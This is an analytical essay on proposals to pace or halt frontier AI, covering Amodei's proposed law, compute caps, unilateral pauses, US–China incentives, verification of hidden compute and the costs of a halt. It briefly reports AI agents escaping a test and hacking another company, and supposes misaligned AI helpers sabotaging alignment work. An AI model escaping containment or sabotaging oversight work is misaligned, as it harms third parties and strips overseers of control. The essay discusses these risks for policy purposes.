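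*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a set procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

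The most unusual part is a speed limit on automated AI research. When a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve later ones, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human involvement or understanding. He distinguishes this from using AI to filter data or speed up calculations on chips, which companies have done for years.

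Dario Amodei wants the law to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Under his proposal, a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage on liability and strongly supports it.

Lifland supports most of these proposals but would pace AI by a different measure. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security, while Lifland would cap the computing power companies devote to AI research and development. Amodei's rule requires someone to judge whether safety has improved enough, and Lifland thinks risk assessment is too immature for regulators to avoid contested decisions. Officials could enforce a cap without making that judgment. But a cap would slow both harmless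 and dangerous research, and algorithmic progress would weaken it over time, as it does any compute limit.

Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

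Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. The later training run presumably starts from a better design and makes up most of the lost time.

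Both descriptions can be right. Six weeks is a long time for a company to delay a product, and it may be enough to fix particular security problems, but it gives the rest of the world very little extra time.

The 14-day wait should do more if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies again with each new model. Lifland predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60–90 day wait is predicted to delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

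Even the longer delays fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, so the other parts of his proposals would have to contribute a lot. Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland believes that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. Both rely to some extent on AI helping with alignment research, but Lifland expects less from it.

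### Moving people and computers

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes the least restrictive version of pacing. Officials would decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. Only after a company crossed a threshold would the government encourage it to move people and computing power out of the dangerous research.

IFP suggests that some of them could help spread existing AI, by running models for more customers or building applications like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Others could make further automation safer, through alignment research or better defences against threats like cyberattacks and engineered viruses. A company that followed this policy might still improve its models much faster than companies do today.

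The "if-then" design reflects how uncertain IFP is about the danger. IFP found that the employees' letter gave no specific justification for its main claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is a good response. There is decent evidence for the first claim. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation by 2028, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a simple forecast of more than 99% of tasks being automated by 2032.

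It is less clear whether automation will make AI improve faster. In Anthropic's own tests, its recent Mythos models were on a new, higher trend, but the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Progress could also slow if data runs short, or if skills learned on problems with checkable answers don't transfer to messier work. In that case, the thresholds might never matter, and the policy would have had very little downside.

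IFP wants governments to start with measures that are worth having even if the danger turns out to be small. For example, American and Chinese officials could draft guidelines together and prepare ways to verify compliance before either country agrees to slow down. This preparation keeps the option of an agreement open. The employees asked for much the same thing.

Waiting for a threshold is risky because research may speed up most just after a company crosses it. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide if capabilities keep growing exponentially. In its most worrying scenario, jumps as big as the one Mythos made in hacking ability come every week or even every day. A government that needed two months to set up its incentives would then be far too late. The incentives may also be too weak, since a company close to automating its own research would be giving up a potentially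 enormous prize.

Reallocation is still the form of restraint most compatible with a national alignment mission. A mission needs researchers and computing power that AI companies already have, and reallocation would free some of both when they were most useful.

### Whether a careful company should stop alone

All these plans depend on governments, or on several companies acting together. A single company that fears superintelligence has to decide what to do in the meantime, and people who worry about AI have argued bitterly since October 2026 about what such a company should do.

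Alexander started the argument with *Against SURA*. SURA is his name for the view that the only ethical course is to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", with no plan for what happens if the race continues. As he defines it, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Its employees, including those who work on alignment, should resign. A country should ban or heavily restrict AI whether or not other countries do.

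Alexander still prefers a global pause. As a fallback, he suggests that the companies that care most about alignment pause together on the brink of superintelligence, for as long as their joint lead lasts, and use their AI for alignment research. Just before a less careful company caught up, they would release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned. He uses "Plan C" for all fallbacks of this kind, so his term covers more than the Plan C in the 2040 scenario.

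The case for delaying a pause is that more capable AI should be much better at alignment research. Tom Davidson thought an international pause might plausibly do ten times as much good if it came when AI could already help significantly with the problems. He would choose a pause in two years over one now, but he accepted that quibbling about the date could be harmful if it made any pause less likely.

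Alexander objects to SURA on the grounds that a company that stops too early wastes this opportunity. If the careful companies drop out and nobody follows, someone who cares less about alignment builds superintelligence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that. But he thinks reasonable forms of stopping alone would, on balance, probably help even the last-minute plan. He also thinks resignations obviously work to raise the alarm. Jacob Coxon's resignation is some evidence for that, since Amodei called for a slowdown within days. The resignation can't have been the only cause, because Amodei had signed the employees' letter six weeks earlier and gave other reasons in his essay.

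A company also has options between racing until catastrophe is close and quitting permanently. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving proposes that one frontier company stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research. Its staff would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause didn't persuade others to stop, the company would resume training. Irving argues that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for a plan like this, because the company doesn't drop out of the race.

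The company could define its pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits everyone, and tighten the definition later as others joined. Alexander might reply that a company could offer to stop if the others did, without going first. Irving doubts that this is easier to arrange, because each company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. But his own plan has the same difficulty, because a company that has already paused must decide whether its rivals have really followed, and resume if they haven't.

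In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection, about trust. He thinks Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as nationalist calls for America to dominate AI, because in both a group decides it is the good side and speeds up so that it can act before the bad side becomes dangerous. He contrasts this "small-coalition" thinking with an older principle, which he learned partly from Alexander's own essays, of treating people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

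The plan does badly by that standard. A Chinese lab may also believe it is the responsible one, and if every lab that believes this tries to extend its lead, they all race. Preparing to win could make an agreement harder to reach, because rivals have little reason to trust a company that is rushing towards superintelligence while promising to stop just in time. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his argument.

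Alexander replied that he also wants a bargain, and puts it first, but disagrees about what to do if bargaining fails. He compared SURA to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace doubts that the government should reward the citizens for this.

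The two sets of comparisons imply different things about how dangerous the careful company is. Ukraine's army isn't likely to kill everyone in Ukraine by accident, but a near-superintelligent AI might kill everyone, whoever builds it. If careful companies are only slightly less likely than others to cause a catastrophe, their lead is worth little and Pace's comparison is better, but if they are much less likely to cause one, Alexander's is better.

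### An example with a six-month lead

Suppose a careful company is 12 months from superintelligence and its only serious rival is 18 months away. The rival won't stop unless something persuades it to.

Under Alexander's plan, the company keeps going for 12 months, stops just short of superintelligence and spends the next six months on alignment. It releases its system shortly before month 18. The plan fails if six months isn't enough, if the company misjudges how close it is to superintelligence, or if its helpers are misaligned and sabotage the work. The company's lead might also shrink, and it would disappear if the rival stole the model in month 12.

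Under Irving's plan, the company stops now and announces that it will resume in two months unless the rival stops too. If the rival stops, both gain time. If not, the company resumes with a four-month lead, reaches the brink in month 14 and has four months left for last-minute alignment work. The plan fails if the rival only pretends to stop, or if the company is so reluctant to resume that it never does.

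If Alexander's company stops unconditionally, it leaves the race, and the rival builds superintelligence in month 18, about when the company would have released its own. Stopping by itself therefore delays superintelligence only if the company's progress had been speeding up the rival. Amodei admits that being ahead does speed up the field. Otherwise, stopping helps only if it persuades the rival or the government to stop.

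A company that took Buterin's objection seriously would offer its rival terms that it would accept in the rival's place, perhaps including shared safety research and mutual inspections. It would also avoid a sprint that the rival could mistake for an attempt to dominate. This approach fails if the rival takes the help and keeps racing.

If the rival ignores the pause, Irving's plan could yield less alignment research than Alexander's, even though the company still gets six months for it, two now and four at the brink. If Davidson's factor of ten applies here, a month at the brink is worth ten months now. Alexander's plan then yields the equivalent of 60 months of today's research, while Irving's yields 42 if the pause fails.

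If the rival stops at once and both stay stopped for two years, the company gets those 24 months and keeps its six-month lead for later, which together are worth as much as 84 months now. With these invented numbers, pausing first beats Alexander's plan only if the rival has at least a 43% chance of following. If a joint pause would last ten years, a 13% chance is enough. If a month at the brink is worth no more than a month now, any chance of the rival following is enough.

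## Whether a halt could be made to hold

Irving's pause works only if the rival is likely enough to follow it, and a halt between countries has the same weakness. Critics expect the United States or China to refuse to join, to join and later abandon the halt, or to cheat in secret. They also argue that better algorithms would make a limit on training compute useless, and that a halt would only let progress build up and then arrive in a sudden jump. The objection about algorithms is the most serious, because it applies even if every government complies.

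### Would rivals carry on?

Carlsmith thinks a country that fears its own superintelligence has a reason to hold back if its rival does. He therefore thinks coordination between the United States and China is easier than people often assume when they treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between AI labs that can't risk slowing down alone.

In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To turn this into a payoff table, suppose each country values the future at 100 if it leads, 40 if its rival leads, 70 if they share power, and 0 if everyone dies. Suppose also that if both race, each is equally likely to win.

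| What the two countries do | Racing carries a 20% risk | Carlsmith's 50–60% risk | Racing kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| You race, your rival slows down | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| You slow down, your rival races | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Both race | 56 | 33 | 0 |

With a 20% risk, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 56 when they could have had 63. With the higher risk, a country does best to match its rival, racing if the rival races (33 beats 16) and slowing down if the rival slows down (63 beats 50). This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It is stable for both countries to race or for both to slow down, so each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other. With these numbers, it should slow down if it sees at least a 57%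 chance that its rival will too. If racing is certain to kill everyone, neither country gains by racing.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to halt if the others do, once the winner's risk of extinction passes 37%. This is a problem for supporters of a halt, many of whom argue that a 10% risk is enough to justify one. A government that believed the 10% figure might have good reason both to sign a treaty and to break it. The threshold depends on how much a country values leading. If leading were worth 80 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 21%, so an agreement to share the benefits of AI would make a halt more stable.

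All of this depends on leaders' beliefs, which may be wrong. Carlsmith points out that a leader who doesn't take the alignment problem seriously may race regardless of what others do, and may not want an agreement. This is why Smith thinks people worried about AI need to frighten China as well as sceptics at home.

Pessimism about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. If each country announces that the other is bound to race, both may do so. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, whose analysis of the game Carlsmith draws on, made fun of this pessimism among AI safety researchers. Some of them thought they might build a machine that could remake the world, but considered it delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people.

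### What China has and what it says

China has much less computing power to race with. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

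The gap in chip production is also large. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. One reason is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI, the research group behind these estimates, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese models are closer to the frontier than the gap in chip production would lead one to expect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that they may be up to nine months behind.

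A country that expects to lose the AI race has a good reason to want a halt. But an American lead makes Washington harder to persuade, because the United States has more to give up and a pause would give a rival time to catch up.

China has made official statements that are compatible with a halt, but it has not promised one. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of these commits China to limiting training. China gives up little by making such statements, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a serious offer. Letting foreign inspectors into a site like Horinger would be much better evidence.

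China can be equally sceptical of the United States. If American leaders call superintelligence a threat to everyone but let their companies keep building it, Chinese negotiators may reasonably conclude that the United States only wants to protect its lead. This is an argument for starting with restrictions at home, as Lifland recommends.

### Breaking out

Aschenbrenner, who wanted billion-dollar alignment projects in 2023, argued a year later that an arms control treaty for superintelligence would be unstable. He reasoned that leaders who understood the technology well enough to fear it would also see that a few months' lead could decide who dominated the world. Either side could break out of the treaty quickly, and each would expect the other to try. He preferred to negotiate from strength and, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, suggested offering China a deal once it's clear that the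 United States "will decisively win".

A government could break out of a halt quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the Horinger site can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At half that speed, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, and Colossus 2 would need about a day. If a halt left such sites running existing models, a government could expel the inspectors and finish a new model before other countries agreed on sanctions.

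The instability argument is weaker against an early halt than against a last-minute pause like Alexander's. If a halt starts when AI is several generations short of superintelligence, a country that breaks it has to build each generation in turn while everyone watches, whereas a single training run might be enough if the halt starts just before superintelligence.

A treaty can also slow down a government that breaks out of it. Connecting chips with slow cables, as the MIRI treaty suggests, would force a government to rewire a data centre before training on it. Carlsmith mentions the harsher idea of building approved data centres where other members could easily attack them if the agreement collapsed.

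Aschenbrenner's critics also reply that his alternative would require more of governments than a ban would. Under his plan, officials would have to understand alignment well enough to judge untested methods, perhaps within months, while staying ahead of China. To support a ban, they only have to be frightened, and governments often ban things that frighten them. This is a good argument against his plan, but it doesn't show that a ban would last. Leaders' temptation to break a ban depends mainly on whether they think they could control what they built, so even a false rumour that somebody had solved alignment might endanger it.

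### What inspectors could see

Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn about a large data centre without visiting it. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much heat it could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers could use. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears around moving fans indicated which buildings were running. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

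An estimate based on images of the Huawei site put its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The images can't show what the chips are computing. Huawei also wasn't hiding the site, and spies would have had plenty of time to notice it. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and the first building started running about 20 months later.

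A government that wanted to hide chips would spread them among ordinary buildings. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about two megawatts, which wouldn't stand out in an industrial city.

Counting chips as they leave the factory is more promising, but the count has to be very accurate. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. If 1% of those were missing from a treaty's register, the missing chips would have the computing power of about 6,900 H100s. Running at half speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in five and a half months, and would reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in under two days. Scher and colleagues think spies could find a cluster of 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one of 1,000, so a cluster equal to 6,900 might escape detection.

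Public estimates are far too inaccurate to rule out a gap of 1%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers. A halt would at least give both governments a reason to share records they now keep secret.

At declared sites, inspectors would instead have to work out what each chip is doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job they run, with the chip-hours it used, so that auditors can add up how much goes to capabilities research. They admit that the basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think that extra safeguards could keep the error around 6%. That may be small enough for pacing, which only requires shifting most of a company's effort. It would be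 far too large for a halt, since 6% of Colossus 2's computing power is nearly as much as all of Horinger's.

Inspections are harder when they require developers to reveal secrets. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to avoid helping other developers. If publishing such evidence is unacceptable, showing it to a Chinese inspector would be too. Carlsmith expects secrecy to be a serious obstacle to any international body that approves new models, because judging whether a model is safe may require knowing exactly how its developers made it. A simple halt avoids this problem until countries want to lift the halt.

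Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. A secret project needs chips, electricity and skilled people, any of which might give it away. But in a stag hunt, where each country prefers to halt only if the other does, each has to be confident that the other is complying. Suspicion could therefore cause a treaty to collapse even if neither country had cheated.

### Better algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress makes training about six times as efficient each year. Epoch AI explains that researchers can measure this by rating models on a common scale, then working out statistically how much of the improvement came from more computing power and how much from better software.

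If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁴ in about 2.6 years (log 100 ÷ log 6). Carlsmith uses an older estimate, in which the number of operations needed halves every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

| Operations needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ today | Halving every eight months | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
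| 10²⁵ (where Sanders's pause starts) | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 10²⁴ (the MIRI treaty's limit) | 4.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 10²² (no approval needed under the MIRI treaty) | 8.9 years | 5.1 years |

New evidence from Anthropic makes this more worrying. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that many took far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Kaplan also said that algorithmic progress had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities.

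The next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Plan A would let companies publish their algorithms, on the assumption that only monitored data centres could use them dangerously. If frontier models need less computing power than the plan assumes, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more than 10²⁶. That is a fair reading, but if the requirement falls sixfold a year, even tripling it would add only about seven months.

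Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would then have to find ever smaller clusters. If 10,000 H100s are enough for a dangerous project now, about 1,700 will be enough after one year, 280 after two and 46 after three. The last figure is below the 100 chips at which Scher and colleagues expect real difficulty in finding clusters. A treaty that limits only computing power might last about three years, which is why the treaty they propose also restricts research.

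Research is hard to restrict because it can happen on a whiteboard. Carlsmith thinks a government could restrict it fairly well at home, as governments already do with some work on chemical and biological weapons. Checking that a rival government isn't running a secret programme is much harder. It might require surveillance so thorough that he finds it frightening in itself, and far more frightening than tracking chips. If neither country can check the other, both may keep racing in secret by improving algorithms alone.

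But progress would probably slow under a halt even without a research ban, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. By this formula, if a secret laboratory somehow had as much research labour as a leading company but only 1% of its computing power, it would progress about an eighth as fast. A hundredfold improvement in efficiency that took the company 2.6 years would take the laboratory about 20 years.

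That figure is only a rough guide, since the formula may not work so far from normal conditions. It also leaves out the effect on AI labour, which much AI research now relies on. AI labour needs chips too, so having less of it would slow the laboratory further.

Many algorithmic improvements also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 10% more efficient. A sixfold annual efficiency gain measured at the frontier might therefore be much smaller for someone with a hidden cluster.

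The worst case is a leak, because a secret laboratory could then steal or read about methods that someone else had tested on a large cluster instead of having to discover them itself. A pause that stopped big training runs but let companies keep doing experiments, as some proposals would, would leave much of this problem in place. Limiting the computing power used for research would do more to slow progress than limiting the size of training runs alone.

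Another option is to limit a measure of capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Better algorithms wouldn't weaken such a limit, because a model that predicted text too well would break it however little computing power its training used. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It ignores the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure its loss, so the limit would work for companies that cooperate but wouldn't help anyone find a secret project.

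### Stored-up progress

Even an effective halt might be dangerous when it ended. During a two-year halt on large training runs, factories might keep making chips and researchers might keep improving algorithms. If computing power grew tenfold in that time, as in the forecast that Barnett and colleagues cite, and algorithms became 36 times as efficient, the first developer to resume could train a model with about 360 times as much effective computing power as before the halt. Without the halt, AI might have reached the same level through a series of models, giving researchers a chance to notice problems along the way.

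Anthropic's six-week training delay, which Lifland's group expects to buy only two or three days, may be a small example.

The objection is strongest against a pause that covers only training and then ends all at once. A halt on chip production would stop hardware from piling up, and limits on research would slow the growth in ideas. Governments could also let developers resume in steps. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause that either solves alignment or ends in a sudden surge of AI progress. He prefers restrictions that continue at each new level of capability and give developers a realistic way to earn approval for the next one.

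That works only if governments are still in control when the halt ends. If the halt collapses because one country defects, nobody will take careful steps. Even then, the jump has to be weighed against what alignment researchers learned during the halt. A two-year halt might be worth the jump if it produced good research, but it would leave everyone worse off if the time was spent only waiting.

### What the precedents show

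Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, much as they would track chips under a halt. The comparison fails in three ways. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability shrinks sixfold a year, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, while a halt would have to restrain the countries furthest ahead. And the world survived North Korea's departure from the treaty in 2003 and its first nuclear test three years later, but it might not survive one country breaking a halt and building superintelligence.

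The ban on biological weapons is a better comparison for algorithms, because much of the work can happen in ordinary-looking laboratories. It is also the most discouraging comparison, because the treaty had no effective means of verification and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it, as Carlsmith notes. A ban on AI research would have the same weakness, although a secret AI project might need far more visible equipment to use what it discovered.

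Human cloning shows that countries can leave a technology alone for a long time. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries have since banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. But human cloning offers little profit and no military advantage, so countries had little reason to compete over it.

Gene editing is a closer match, because it has real medical value and a small team can do it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, despite a broad scientific consensus against it. A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. This shows that China can punish dangerous research when it wants to, but the punishment came after the babies were born, and a law against superintelligence would have to stop the first offender. He Jiankui also announced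 his work, which a secret government project wouldn't do.

These cases are strong evidence that restraint is possible. But none of them involved a technology that was all at once enormously valuable, easier to build every year and potentially fatal the first time anyone broke the rules.

### How long a halt might last

Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably be confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. He is much less optimistic about halts lasting decades, mainly because of algorithmic progress. He still thinks restraint is worth serious effort, since the first few years are probably the most valuable for alignment research. But he accepts that the risks of concentrating power or helping authoritarian states could outweigh the benefits of a particular halt, even when some danger from misalignment remains.

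He made this assessment in March 2026, using the slower estimate of algorithmic progress. On that estimate, a rogue developer with 1% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused frontier in about four and a half years. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would take 2.6 years. "A few years" is still a reasonable guess, but a halt that relies on chips alone now looks more likely to last two or three years than five. The halt could last much longer if research slows down as much as Tadepalli's formula implies.

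Research on verification could narrow this range. Inspectors could monitor a working cluster while a skilled team tried to train a forbidden model on it, in a test similar to the contest that IFP proposes. If the inspectors caught nearly every attempt, even when the team used only 1% of the chips, critics would have a much weaker case about cheating at declared sites. If the team usually went undetected, supporters of a halt would have to argue for switching the chips off, which would cost far more.

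A second test would measure how quickly algorithms improve under a compute limit. A government could give good researchers 1,000 chips and the help of current AI for a year, then measure how much they reduced the computing power needed for a given capability. If they came close to a sixfold reduction, supporters of a halt should plan for it to last two or three years and have an alignment programme ready to use the time. If they made little progress, critics could no longer claim that better algorithms would soon defeat a compute limit. The government would have to keep any successful methods secret, because their release would shorten the halt.

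## What a halt would cost, and how much safety is worth

Even if every country obeyed a halt, people would go without whatever more capable AI could have given them, possibly including cures for the diseases that will kill most of them. Governments would have to monitor chip owners and researchers, and some critics fear that the restrictions would never be lifted. Supporters of a halt think these drawbacks are minor compared with the risk of extinction. Economists have tried to measure the drawbacks and the risk in the same units, but their answers vary enormously depending on a few assumptions.

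### Lost science and freedom of inquiry

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the general case against a ban in The Dispatch in December 2025. According to ITIF's summary, he argued that proposals for a ban "rest on speculation, not evidence". In his view, today's AI systems are tools, not autonomous threats, and they already help with medicine, materials science and climate research. He argued that a ban would stop this progress, weaken the economy and national security, and break with an American tradition of protecting the freedom to think and innovate. He would rather have the government monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems.

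The charge of speculation was stronger when Castro made it. Since then, more than a thousand OpenAI agents have escaped a test and hacked another company, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems are only tools. Extinction is still speculative, but so is the idea that superintelligence would be safe. Audits and incident monitoring are a sensible way to manage a technology if people can learn from the first accident, but supporters of a halt doubt that people would get that chance.

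How much science a halt would stop depends on its terms. Under the MIRI treaty, people could keep using existing models, and developers could ask for exceptions for medical technology, so most of the work on Castro's list could continue. The world would lose the discoveries that unbuilt models would have made, and that loss could be large. For example, if governments had stopped AI at the level of GPT-4 in 2023, AI would not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

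The objection about freedom of inquiry is strongest against a ban on research, such as the one in the MIRI treaty. It is much weaker against a limit on training compute, because researchers could still think and publish freely.

### Living with surveillance

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds the idea of a national or global regulator of intelligence so off-putting that he would rather gamble on people working things out. In September 2026 he wrote, "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." Reece (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage but wasn't sure he agreed.

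The amount of surveillance depends on what governments have to find. Most people would never notice a register of expensive chip clusters. A research ban is more intrusive, since officials would investigate people for their ideas. If algorithms kept improving until a home computer could train a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor ordinary people or give up enforcing the halt. The surveillance therefore gets worse the longer a halt lasts, so Thompson's objection is much stronger against a halt of several decades than against one of two or three years.

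We can put rough numbers on Thompson's preference. If you care only about your own life, living the rest of it at 90% of its present quality is about as bad as a 10% chance of dying now. So if you think the surveillance would make your life 1% worse, it's worth accepting to remove any risk of death above 1%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Someone who shared that estimate, and thought a halt would remove the risk, would have reason to refuse only if they expected life under the halt to be less than half as good as it is now. By refusing, Thompson would also be accepting the risk for everyone else, including people who mind surveillance less than he does.

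### A pause that never ends

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably end AI development permanently. On this account, progress depends on cheaper chips and growing investment. Chips get cheaper over decades, while investment drives most of the recent progress but depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would frighten investors, who would be hard to win back, and lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. The essay also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone now alive would die of something else.

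*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raised a similar worry earlier, but about politics instead of money. Governments may never lift their bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit, and they might never lift a pause on AI either.

Katja Grace dismisses both worries in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She compares the fear that a halt would be permanent to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out in case he can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology forever. She also thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" next to those of regulating it too little, because a badly designed rule would usually just slow AI down more than anyone intended.

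Grace is probably right that a financial slump wouldn't last forever. AI has recovered from winters before, and if chips kept getting cheaper, as wolajacy expects, restarting would cost less every year. Political resistance could last longer. Several rich countries turned against nuclear power for decades even though it was valuable, which makes it a better comparison than cloning, where there is so little money. Someone who is 70 now probably wouldn't live to see the end of a delay that long.

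It is also hard to believe both that a halt would collapse within a few years and that it would never end, because countries' incentives to break it, such as profit and military power, would also be incentives to lift it.

### What removing a 1% risk is worth

American officials use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure is based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying, not the price at which anyone would sell their life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

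Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this figure to extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that removing a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. American GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income. This sum is easier to justify because the payment protects perhaps 40 years of life and people could spread it over a decade or two.

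For 340 million Americans, the total comes to $34 trillion. By the same standard, CAISI's entire 2026 budget, up to $10 million, equals the value of one life. The table shows how much a year of spending would have to lower the chance of extinction to be worth the money, counting only American lives.

| One year of spending | Cost per American | Fall in the chance of extinction needed |
|---|---|---|
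| CAISI in 2026 ($10 million) | 3 cents | 1 in 340 million |
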